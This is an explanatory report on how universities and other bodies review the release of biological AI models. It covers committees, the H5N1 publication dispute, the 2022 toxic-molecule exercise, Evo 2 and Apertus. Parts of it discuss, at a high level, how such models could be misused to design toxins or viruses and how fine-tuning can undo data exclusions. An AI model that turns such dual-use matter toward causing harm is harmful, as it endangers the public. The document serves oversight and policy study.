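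Universities raised similar problems four months later. *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* (2025), a set of slides from COGR, an association of research universities, includes a presentation by Sherry Bohn, then president of the main professional body for biosafety. She warned that biosafety committees were becoming hard to staff, and that many lacked the coordinators and analysts that IRBs may have. The policy also seemed to require reviews before a grant was awarded, so committees could spend time on projects that never received funding.

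Universities that tried to estimate their caseload expected it to be small. Penn State identified eight affected projects, only four of them federally funded. Cornell counted 22 research groups working with relevant agents. It set up a working group of faculty, safety staff, lawyers and IT specialists, appointed a coordinator, and wrote a questionnaire to help researchers decide whether to refer their own projects. Most of the expense of such a system comes from searching for the few projects that matter, and a university has to pay for the search even if it finds none. The same would be true of AI models, since a campus might release dozens a year and have only one that deserved a close look.

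Practitioners have since begun to write their own guidance. In September 2026, according to Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026), Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were seeking comments on a preliminary white paper on implementing the July 2026 policy. If several universities adopted the finished paper, they might interpret the policy more consistently than if each worked alone. A federal order to review AI models would probably need similar guidance, written by people with less experience.

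### The skills that a model review needs

Biosafety officers struggled with the 2024 policy even though they knew the organisms. A committee reviewing model weights would need at least four kinds of knowledge, and the current membership rules ensure only part of one.

| Skill | What the reviewer has to judge | Whether the present rules require it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning evaluation | Whether the developers' tests would have revealed a dangerous capability | No |
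| The threatened field, such as virology or toxicology | Whether the model's output would help someone cause harm, and how much it adds to existing tools | Partly: biosafety committees and the dual-use committees need relevant life sciences expertise |
| Security | Who might misuse the model, what else they would need, and whether someone could steal weights under managed access | Not locally; the 2026 national panel must include cybersecurity expertise |
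| Safeguards | Whether protections such as refusals or the removal of risky training data would survive fine-tuning | No |

The first two skills are hard to separate. Suppose the protein-design group reports that its model produced no working toxins in a test. A machine learning specialist would ask how many attempts the group made, and whether it first tried fine-tuning the model on toxin sequences, as a determined misuser might. A toxicologist would ask how the group knew the designs wouldn't work, since it hadn't made any of them. A committee lacking either specialist might not notice that the test was too easy to pass or that it measured the wrong thing.

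The committee also needs security expertise to judge whether a likely attacker could turn a design into a physical molecule, and whether the attacker would find an easier method that needs no AI. University information security staff mostly protect networks and data, and few will have studied how people acquire biological weapons. For a fine-tuned language model, the relevant threat might be fraud or hacking, which a virologist can do little to assess. Five fixed members can't cover all these fields, so the committee would need regular members and a list of specialists to call on.

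The Carnegie Classification, which groups American universities by their research activity, puts 187 in its top category. Most of these probably have a machine learning researcher, a microbiologist and a security specialist. Far fewer will have anyone who has tested a biological AI model for dangerous capabilities or tried to break its safeguards, because both activities are new and AI companies compete for the people who can do them. Perhaps a few dozen universities could fill all four roles from their own staff, and fewer could once they had excluded the developers' collaborators. Smaller institutions that release models would have to bring in nearly all their reviewers from outside.

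Training could narrow the gap more for some skills than for others. A biosafety officer can learn in a few days what fine-tuning is and which questions to ask about training data. Judging whether a test was good enough takes practice with real models, and a committee that sees three models a year won't get that practice.

### Local experts and outsiders

The people on campus who best understand a model are often its developers and their friends. Existing rules bar committee members from reviewing their own projects, which is easy to manage in a large field such as cell biology but can exclude almost everyone in a small one. Suppose a university has six people who can evaluate protein-design models. Three of them built the one under review, a fourth is applying for a grant with them, and a fifth runs a competing group. The sixth is free to review it, but the lead developer sits on the committee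 that will consider her for promotion next year.

Current rules cover only some of this. Under the Common Rule, a member with a conflicting interest can still give the board information it asks for, which is a sensible way to use the developers' knowledge. But the rule doesn't define a conflicting interest, so each board has to decide whether friendship, rivalry or dependence on a senior colleague counts. Rivals may want to delay the release, and they would get an early look at unpublished work. The university may also have an interest if it hopes to license the model or announce it before a competitor does.

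Outsiders have fewer ties to the developers, but many would know too little. A community member or a law professor can ask good questions, such as whether anyone has checked a claim about the training data, but can't tell whether a technical answer is evasive. If no one else on the committee can either, the developers will in effect be reviewing themselves, because the members will have no other source of information.

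An expert from another university would avoid most of this problem. Local knowledge matters a good deal in biosafety but much less for an open-weight release, so the usual objection that outsiders lack it is weaker here. A biosafety committee needs to know whether the ventilation works and whether a laboratory's staff follow instructions, but a model will behave the same way on any suitable computer. An outside reviewer could test it remotely on the university's own servers, so the university wouldn't have to send out copies of the weights before deciding whether to publish them. Local staff would still have to confirm some facts, such as which data the group used and who already has access.

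Outside experts have their own interests. The field is small, so many of them will have written papers with the developers or hope to. Others work for AI companies, which may sell a competing product or prefer looser norms on release. A university could require reviewers to disclose these ties and ask two from different kinds of employer to test the model separately. The committee would have to pay for both reviews, but if the reviewers disagreed, it would know that the question was still open.

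## What happened when review was extended to computational research

Most of the evidence on review committees comes from clinical studies and laboratory work, but a few institutions have tried reviewing computational research. Their reviewers mostly examined proposals or papers, not trained model weights. Their experience can show how long such a review takes, what reviewers notice and whether researchers tolerate it, but not whether it prevents harm, because none of the institutions measured whether anyone later misused the work.

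### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's IRB, like most others, doesn't review AI research unless it involves human subjects. In 2020 a group of Stanford academics set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to consider harm to people other than research subjects. They had no regulation to enforce, but the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives research grants across the university, agreed not to release a grant until the applicants had completed the review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when a panel of academics considered 41 proposals.

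Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with the grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other countries. They then set out general principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue it was unlikely.

HAI carries out its usual scientific review first, so the panel sees only proposals that HAI wants to fund. At least two panellists read each one, including one who knows the general field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals with the highest ratings, and either clears a proposal or asks the applicants to respond. The applicants don't learn who wrote the first comments, and the chairs handle any later correspondence,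 so panellists are less likely to fall out with colleagues. Once the panel is satisfied, it recommends the grant and HAI releases the money. The panel can also recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

In the first year the panel asked for a response on all six large proposals and on 10 of the 35 smaller ones, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. This could mean that the applicants fixed the problems or that the panel settled for too little. At least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects.

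The commitments the panel accepted varied a lot in strength. A team building AI tutors agreed to design its software on the assumption that a teacher is in the room and to test it with diverse groups of students, which constrains the product itself. A team developing a sensor for stress at work recognised that oppressive employers and governments might use it for surveillance. After two rounds of comments, the team promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper it wrote. The panel thought this appropriate to the level of risk. That may be right for a small grant, but anyone who copies the sensor can leave out the privacy features.

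Another team planned models that interpret remote sensing data, such as satellite images, for environmental purposes. The applicants recognised that authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to collect their own training data. They also promised to work only on sustainability. The panellists objected that identifying a possible misuse does not prevent it, and that the applicants were only assuming a malicious user would prefer other data. They still cleared the project without asking for a reply. If the team later published the weights, its promise would bind only the developers.

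### What the Stanford researchers thought of it

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the ESR again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed at once would do so only if they had to. Overall, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their research, but the sample was small, and the scheme's own website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

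The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made. One team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others were at such an early stage that they could only say they expected the review to shape their work. One couldn't act on the panel's comments because they concerned data collection, which was already complete.

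Several people wanted more help than the panel gave them. A medical researcher complained that it listed ethical issues without saying how serious they were or whether the benefits outweighed them. A committee that approves model releases couldn't leave those judgments to the developers, since they are the main thing it would have to decide.

These results probably make the scheme look somewhat better than it is. Bernstein and colleagues both ran the ESR and evaluated it, though they had outsiders do the interviews. They didn't measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen this grant programme because it included an ethics review. The survey got no response from a third of the projects. Researchers may also say that a review influenced them when it only changed how they described their plans.

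There is stronger evidence that panellists noticed risks the applicants hadn't mentioned, which happened in 26 of the 35 smaller projects. Applicants' most common concern was whether their data represented everyone, while panellists' was harm to particular groups. Both regularly raised dual use. Almost none of the researchers interviewed had been through a structured ethics review of this kind, so for most of them the panel was the first outsider to ask how someone might abuse their work.

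However, the panel had no obvious expert in biosecurity. Its members came from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology, and their listed interests ranged from robotics to medical ethics. They were better equipped to spot a biased hiring tool than to assess a protein-design model. The organisers also did not check whether two sets of panellists would raise the same concerns about the same proposal, which they acknowledged they needed to do before expanding the scheme.

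### How the Stanford scheme has lasted

The ESR has continued after its pilot. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI's *2024 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*, a call for proposals, lists the review's recommendations among its selection criteria. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which had an August 2026 deadline, also mentions the review.

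The Stanford review has also stayed fairly quick. According to Stanford University, the panel and the applicants exchange comments over one to two weeks. The veterans' clinics typically took months to approve a single observational study. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an ethics board has to approve a study's details and the Stanford panel considers only its broad design. But a single panel with a short form and a funder waiting for its answer can evidently work fast enough for AI researchers to tolerate.

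By 2024, researchers or panellists had identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of HAI projects. In the first year, dual use had come up in at most 18 of the 35 smaller projects. AI had become more capable since then, but the mix of projects may also have changed, or the staff who sorted the comments may have used broader categories. Whatever the reason, if a university required a full security review for every project with some potential for misuse, it would be reviewing most of its AI research. It would need a much narrower test to find the few models that deserve a full review.

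One project resembled the models that worry biosecurity experts. The applicants wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. An example in the ESR's form helped them see that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons, and they promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more. The applicants consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR of their own accord. The ESR then started to develop its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

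In this case, the review did what its founders hoped by making researchers take seriously a danger they might have overlooked. But the panel had no standard for resolving the problem it had found. The promise to monitor users would also have been worthless after an open-weight release.

The ESR's only leverage is the grant. Bernstein and colleagues answer the charge that it threatens academic freedom by pointing out that researchers can get funding elsewhere. That is a good defence of a scheme meant to make researchers think, but the same option would be a serious flaw in a scheme meant to stop dangerous releases, because a team that expected a refusal could apply to another funder.

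### Germany's committees for security-relevant research

German universities have taken a different approach, using committees with a broad remit but no power to compel. In 2014 the country's main public research funder, the German Research Foundation, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, recommended that institutions set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research. Many universities and research institutes have done so. The committees consider whether others could misuse a project's results to do serious harm, for example to life, health, freedom or the environment.

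The committees take cases from any discipline. A computer scientist can bring a model to the same committee that advises a virologist, and nobody first has to decide whether model weights count as a biological agent. This avoids the scope problem that keeps models away from American biosafety committees and ethics boards. It also means members will often face subjects they know little about, so they depend heavily on outside experts and on the researcher who brought the case.

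The committees advise, and the researcher remains responsible for deciding whether to go ahead. This suits a country whose constitution protects the freedom of research, and it probably makes researchers more willing to ask for help. The drawback for open-weight releases is that a developer who disagrees with the committee can upload the weights anyway, and one who never thought about misuse may not consult it at all. An American university could copy the committees' broad remit but require approval for at least a short list of risky models.

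### Ethics review at the NeurIPS conference

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so a conference can set rules for the whole field without involving universities. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a section on the "broader impact" of their work. A group of ethics experts reviewed the papers that technical reviewers had flagged as problematic, according to *Atomist or holist?*, an article on how different disciplines discuss AI ethics.

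This design spared the experts from reading thousands of papers. But it relied on technical reviewers to recognise ethical problems, when they had volunteered to judge mathematics and experiments. They might never have referred a protein-design paper with excellent results and an unremarkable title to the experts.

The statements had a mixed reception. *Atomist or holist?* lists complaints about a lack of guidance and purpose, the time the statements took, and the biases of both authors and referees. It still counts them as progress, because researchers could no longer presume that their work would benefit the world. Other conferences followed, some less strictly. In 2022 the organisers of CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, "strongly" encouraged authors to discuss the consequences of their work but did not require it.

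Since 2021, NeurIPS has had authors fill in a checklist instead of requiring a separate statement. The checklist covers social impact and other matters, such as reproducibility. Authors must say whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, and they may answer no if they give a reason. The checklist is easier to complete than an essay and mentions release directly, but it is a check on what the authors wrote, and reviewers don't have to examine the model's weights.

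A conference also has little power over a release. Its organisers can refuse a paper, but by then many authors have already posted a preprint, often with the code and the weights. Bernstein and colleagues make the related criticism that conferences enforce such requirements only at the end of the research, after the authors have chosen their data and methods.

### What practitioners said in April 2025

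The National Science Foundation sponsored a workshop on 3 and 4 April 2025 where people who decide whether to share biological data and models discussed their experiences. The 250 participants came from government, universities, companies, charities and journals. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the National Academies' record of the event, presents their remarks as individual views, not findings. The speakers had some reason to describe their own institutions kindly, but several were frank about what wasn't working.

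According to the National Academies, Jim Brase of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that the lab was extending its dual-use reviews to computational research. Most of its projects combine computing with experiments, and staff make decisions about releasing data and models every day, often with outside partners. Brase said that staff lacked the tools and policies to make these decisions consistently or to defend them. Livermore has far more security expertise than an ordinary university, so if its staff struggle to be consistent, a campus committee that meets once a month is unlikely to do better with the same lack of tools and policies.

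The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that builds and hosts biological AI models, had trouble finding guidance it could adopt. Girish Patangay said it brought in outside experts and wrote its own framework for managing the risks of all its biological models. This is sensible for one organisation, but if every university wrote its own framework, one might accept a model that another judged too dangerous, much as ethics boards have disagreed about identical studies.

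The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes scientific journals, has a committee that examines papers with dual-use potential. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said the committee had asked authors to change manuscripts but had never rejected one on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. Most microbiology papers are harmless, and small cuts may have been enough to make the rest safe to publish. But the committee may also have found it hard to refuse finished work.

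Two companies had asked outside experts to assess risk, with opposite results. Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, had written a report with Microsoft on weaknesses in the software that screens DNA orders. James Diggans of Twist said the reviewers' opinions on publishing it varied widely with their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because information tended to be removed from the text until everyone was satisfied. According to the National Academies, nobody could check who was right, since that would have meant making the proteins and testing whether they worked as weapons.

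EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds protein models, came closest at the workshop to the kind of review a university would need. Its staff test a model on tasks such as predicting the structure of viral proteins. Outside experts then judge whether the model would make harm more likely or easier, and whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. The company can respond by filtering out some sequences, limiting access to vetted partners or releasing the model in stages.

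These experts agreed fairly easily. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale suggested that this was because the company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. The instruction is an easy way to make reviewers more consistent, and a university could copy it. But the experts may have agreed partly because the company had set aside the questions that divide people most, including what a model might enable in a few years. The company also ran the process itself and had an interest in releasing its product.

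### Whether tiered access can hold

Many people at the workshop favoured tiered access, in which developers release low-risk models openly and put stricter conditions on riskier ones. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press pointed out that a developer can release a little and then decide at each step whether to release more.

Brase doubted that this would work for the products he knew. He argued that a system for designing molecules is hard to share in part, so a person either has access to it or doesn't. He also thought that developers lose control of the system as soon as they give it to anyone, because that person can pass it on.

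His second objection is strong if the approved users receive the weights. One careless or dishonest user out of 500 would be enough to turn managed access into an open-weight release, and the developers might not find out who was responsible. The objection is much weaker if the weights stay on the developers' server and users only send requests to it, because users never hold a copy and the developers can keep records and close accounts. But this arrangement loses some of the scientific value of sharing, since outsiders can't freely examine the model's internals or retrain it.

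Managed access also requires somebody to run the server. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, thought that a tiered system would be fairly easy to build but that deciding who should be responsible for it would be harder, and she didn't think it should be the researchers. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, said that academic groups and small start-ups couldn't afford such systems without government money. A committee that imposed managed access on a group with no budget for it would in practice be refusing the release.

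Dryad's routine follows the same idea but takes less work. Its staff check every submission for sensitive material before publishing it, and if they decide against publication, they direct the authors to a repository with tighter access. University libraries already employ people who do similar work on data. These staff could check that a group had completed its review before a file went online, though they couldn't judge what a model can do.

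### Early review and late review

The most common complaint at the workshop was that review happens too late. Imperiale said that the publication stage is "way too late in the process" to stop anything. Authors who meet resistance at one journal can try others until one accepts the paper. He also thought that most people who do this kind of review don't really know what the concerns are. Valda Vinson of *Science* admitted that journals have no good general solution and handle security cases one at a time.

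Journals are in an even weaker position with AI models. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that developers can release weights on almost any website, whether before they submit a paper, with the preprint or at any later point. Some never write a paper. According to the National Academies, Steinn Sigurðsson, who works with the preprint server arXiv, said that removing a paper tends to draw attention to it, so leaving a risky one up may sometimes be safer.

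Early review has obvious attractions. If the protein-design group had to discuss misuse in its grant proposal, it could decide to leave dangerous viruses out of the training data at almost no cost. Making that decision after training might mean paying for all the computing again. A funder can also delay a grant before the work begins, while a journal editor can't recall a file that has already been released. Teaching researchers about dual use might also help. Sean Ekins, whose team used its drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules as an exercise, told the workshop that he had never been trained in dual use and that nobody was overseeing him because he owned his company.

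Reviewers who see only a proposal have no model to test, so they must guess what it will be able to do, and the developers may not know either. Plans can also change. A group might promise a model of plant enzymes, then add viral proteins a year later because they improved the results. Bernstein and colleagues hoped to deal with such changes by asking grant holders for a brief update in their annual reports. The updates would catch some changes, but reviewers still wouldn't test anything.

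It is also unclear who would do the early review. Several speakers wanted funders to take the lead. Brase warned that government funders may lack the motivation or the expertise and will look to research institutions for advice. Patangay, speaking partly as a funder, said that the researchers who build a model know it best. Imperiale replied that researchers know their work but are optimistic about it and often unaware of the risks. Before the 2024 dual-use policy was due to take effect, one university stopped preparing for it to wait for the funding agencies. Funders and universities could easily end up waiting for each other in the same way over AI.

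Some participants suggested registering computational projects before they start and assessing the risk of every one, even the least worrying. The National Academies report that the register might be run by an institutional body like those that review laboratory work, or by a new external body with a wider reach. A university could register and assess projects with a short form, but the form would have to cover privately funded and student projects too, or it would miss the same models that funding conditions miss.

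Imperiale's complaint applies less strongly to pre-release review. A journal editor often sees a paper after the weights are public, while a university committee could require its approval before anyone uploads them. This review would come late in the project but still in time to prevent the release. The committee could also examine the model itself, which no funder can do. But it would be under pressure to approve the release, since by then the group would have spent its grant, a doctoral student might need the publication to graduate, and a rival group might be about to release something similar. An early conversation about the training data would make a late refusal less likely and less surprising.

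## What past decisions to publish or withhold show

Michael Imperiale thinks publication is too late for a security review. His view comes from his experience as a founding member of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) and as a participant in the best-documented dispute over whether to publish dangerous research. Three later cases involve AI models and are much less well documented.

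### The H5N1 papers

In October 2011 the board received two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. NIH had funded both groups, which had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

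The board debated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of e-mails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the vote as unanimous. This was the first time the board had asked for such a restriction since it was set up in 2005.

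As Epstein points out, the board had no legal authority to control publication or require changes. But HHS announced in December that it would follow the board's advice, so this lack of authority doesn't fully explain why the plan failed. It failed mainly because nobody could find a way to give the details to some people and keep them from everyone else. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told the board in March 2012 that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up such a system quickly. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". Without such a system, the board had to choose between full publication and none.

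A university committee that wants managed access for a model would face the same two options if nobody had set up a server in advance.

Opinion was also shifting toward publication. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by academic flu researchers, called for the papers to be published in full. Both groups then revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. Members spent two hours reading the new versions and questioned both groups. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

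NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses didn't seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses probably were both. The majority also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild, while the minority doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of them soon.

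The board's 18 specialists read the same paper, questioned its author and still disagreed about what his virus could do. When ethics boards give different answers on identical studies, then, carelessness may not be the only cause. Reviewers of an AI model could run more tests on it to settle some of their disagreements, which the board couldn't do with a virus in Rotterdam.

Some members also complained about the process. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he hadn't had enough time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed. Michael Osterholm wrote that the presentations were one-sided in favour of publication, but the NIH official in charge of the board disputed this. NIH had funded the research, and it also managed the board and gave grants to some of its members. Imperiale told Scientific American that the risk of offending NIH had crossed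 his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience in voting to publish both papers.

In April 2012, NIH Director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the NSABB's new advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The Dutch government had more legal power than the American board. It treated Fouchier's paper as an export that needed a licence because it saw no other way to intervene, according to UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. He might have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). A district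 court upheld the requirement in 2013, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need permits too. In 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling, reasoning that the lower court should never have taken the case because Fouchier already had his licence. The courts never settled whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

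### Whether a committee would have changed the H5N1 decision

The university's institutional biosafety committee (IBC) approved the Wisconsin experiments, according to Kawaoka in *Gain-of-function studies of influenza viruses*. A timeline in *H5N1 Merry-Go-Round*, a talk by a Wisconsin associate dean (Mellon, 2012), shows that the IBC and a campus biosecurity task force reviewed the project for biosafety and dual use at the grant stage. The NSABB later agreed that both laboratories had worked under appropriate safety conditions. The containment review seems to have worked, but it didn't settle what the researchers should publish. The dual-use review is harder to excuse, because it took place years before the dispute and evidently didn't prepare anyone for it. Mellon describes the university's reaction to the board's first recommendation as "surprise and shock".

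An institutional review board (IRB) would have had no say, since the research involved no human participants.

An institutional review entity (IRE) might have helped more by allowing an earlier, calmer decision. Epstein concludes that the 2012 and 2014 policies would have covered the H5N1 research if they had existed when the scientists proposed it. The researchers, their university and the funder would then have had to agree on a plan for the results before there were any. But the papers would probably still have come out in full, because NIH, which would also have had to approve the plan, had commissioned the research after a panel of experts made it a priority in 2006.

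Wisconsin tightened its procedure in 2012. According to Mellon, a researcher who may have dual-use results now talks to a subcommittee of the IBC, then the full IBC votes, then the task force votes, and the university reports the outcome to NIH. The university has also checked finished manuscripts. *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus*, a paper on bird flu in dairy cattle, reports that the subcommittee reviewed the grant under the 2024 policy, that a university official reviewed the manuscript, and that both concluded the research wasn't dual-use research of concern. A university could add a similar check before a group uploads model weights, although this example doesn't show whether the official would ever refuse.

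Nobody is known to have used either H5N1 paper to cause harm. The dispute slowed research, because flu scientists voluntarily paused this kind of experiment for about a year. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that scientists know less than they should about the H5N1 strain now infecting birds and cows because research on the virus has been so hard. She may be right, but nobody can observe what scientists would have learned without the restrictions. A committee that withholds an AI model would also hold back research, and the loss would be just as hard to measure.

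### The 2022 paper on toxic molecules

The drug-discovery case involved almost no review. Sean Ekins's team ran its toxic-molecule exercise for a conference talk, using public data, and described it in a 2022 paper. Ekins told the National Academies workshop that he had no dual-use training or oversight, had not assessed the benefits and risks, and had no plan for reducing the risks.

The paper got some scrutiny before publication, including efforts to censor it. But someone then put it online by mistake, and it stayed freely available for a month. A decision to delay publication is only as reliable as the website's publishing controls, and the same mistake with model weights would be worse.

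Government agencies and the press took notice. Ekins said that people also contacted him wanting to use the technology for malicious purposes, including chemical weapons, and that he refused. He could refuse only because he hadn't published the weights. It's unclear how serious or capable these people were, but this is a rare sign that publicity about a model can attract malicious users.

Ekins and his colleagues later published recommendations that included training for students and scientists, advice from several outside experts, and acceptance of oversight. Ekins said he would probably not have published the first paper if he had foreseen the consequences.

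The experiment was less alarming than its reputation suggests, because the model only predicted that the molecules would be toxic. Someone would still have to make and test them. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) adds that a transmissible virus is much harder to design than a toxic molecule, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI could help cause a pandemic.

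Even at a university with all three committees, none would have had to review the exercise, because it involved no engineered DNA, human participants or listed agents. A committee with a broader remit might well have made a difference. Ekins seems to have needed much the same prompt as the Stanford applicants who recognised the danger of their toxicity algorithm after reading an example on a review form.

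### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of its training

Evo 2 is a genome model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, released in February 2025 with Stanford, other universities and the chip company Nvidia. The developers trained it on DNA from across the tree of life. They published the weights, the code and the training data, from which they had removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi.

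Evo 2's developers themselves chose to exclude data on viruses that infect humans, and they did so before training, when it took the least effort. The exclusion worked as intended at first. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 performed poorly on tasks involving these viruses, and that ESM3, a protein model whose developers left out viral proteins, had a similar drop in performance. Later work found that further training can partly reverse the effect of such exclusions.

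Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired the National Academies' study of AI in the life sciences, told the Academies' workshop that withholding data makes a model less useful for developing treatments and vaccines. She also doubted that it would stop someone determined, who could retrain the model on other data. Both points are fair, but withholding data still makes misuse harder, because a person has to find suitable data, know how to train the model on it and check whether the result is any good. This would deter a curious amateur, and a skilled team might not have needed Evo 2 anyway. Bloomfield and colleagues would also restrict access to the riskiest new data, sorted into tiers, so that fewer people could restore what the developers removed.

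Because the training data is public, outsiders can also check that the viruses are missing from it. Most developer claims about safeguards are harder to verify.

Expert views of what these models could do changed quickly after the release. In March 2025, the National Academies concluded that existing AI tools couldn't design a self-replicating virus from scratch, partly because there wasn't enough suitable data. Six months later, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. They pose no direct danger to people, and the designs were based on a known virus, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But a committee that had approved a release based on the March assessment would have wanted to reconsider by September, when it would have been too late to withdraw an open-weight model.

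An IBC or IRB would not have reviewed Evo 2's release, for the same reasons as in the Ekins case. The 2024 policy, which encouraged universities to oversee risky biological models, wasn't due to take effect until May 2025. If a university had asked its IRE to review Evo 2, the committee would probably have suggested removing dangerous viruses from the training data, which the developers had already done. A more useful request would have been to test, before release, how easily a user could reverse the exclusion. A bad result might have led to managed access, at least for a while. A competent committee had its best chance of changing the outcome with Evo 2, but few committees would have had a member who knew to ask for that test.

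### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in two sizes in September 2025, and published the training data and code along with the weights. The same institutions developed, reviewed and published the model, and Swiss law didn't require them to get anyone else's approval.

Their technical report documents a good deal of checking. They left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training, including copies made before the opt-out. They filtered out personal information and toxic text, and trained the model in a way that makes it less likely to repeat passages word for word. They also ran standard tests for biased and harmful answers, and published documentation aimed at the EU AI Act.

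Most of the effort on Apertus went into protecting the people whose words are in the training data. This is close to an ethics board's usual concerns, so a board reviewing Apertus would have recognised the privacy measures and might have found little to add. Neither an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) nor an American-style institutional review entity (IRE) would have had grounds to review a language model.

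A security reviewer would probably have found that Apertus gives a criminal or a weapons maker very little help beyond what other models already give, because companies had already released open-weight models that were at least as capable. Refusing the release would have deprived the universities of a useful research tool and hardly hindered anyone with bad intentions. On this evidence the decision to release it looks right, and it would probably have been the same if any of the three committees had been involved. The same reasoning would not apply to a university model that could do something existing models could not.

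A committee could learn from how the developers documented Apertus. Their documentation lets a sceptical reader inspect the data and rerun the tests instead of trusting the applicant, as one ethics board did when GAO sent it a fake study.

### How common safeguards are

Evo 2 and Apertus were both released with unusual care. In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a survey of about 370 biological AI models and found that only around 3% had any safeguards. Evo 2's developers joined a small minority by leaving dangerous data out of the training set.

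Many biological models do narrow jobs, such as predicting whether an enzyme will survive heating, and need no safeguards, so the 3% figure doesn't show that the other 97% of developers were reckless. The survey also depends on what developers write about their models, so it could miss precautions they didn't mention. Judging whether 3% is too low would require knowing how many of the models were dangerous.

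In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools. From more than 1,100 tools, they picked 57 of the most advanced and rated how useful each would be to someone planning harm. They put 13 in the group of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open.

The 13 tools make up 23% of the 57 sampled, but the share across all biological tools is surely lower, because the researchers chose leading ones. If the sample included every dangerous tool, the share across all tools would be little more than 1%. The true figure probably lies in between. For a university, this supports a quick check of every biological model and a full review of very few.

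A high rating means that a tool could help someone cause harm, not that it has. The National Academies noted a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of such tools. The two counts are therefore better evidence of the field's release practices than of its dangers. They show that leaving release decisions to developers has produced few safeguards, even for the tools rated most concerning.

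### Famous cases and quiet ones

People remember the dispute over the H5N1 papers because it was unusual. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* calls it "the exceptional case". Most decisions about risky research attract no attention and may go better or worse than the famous ones.

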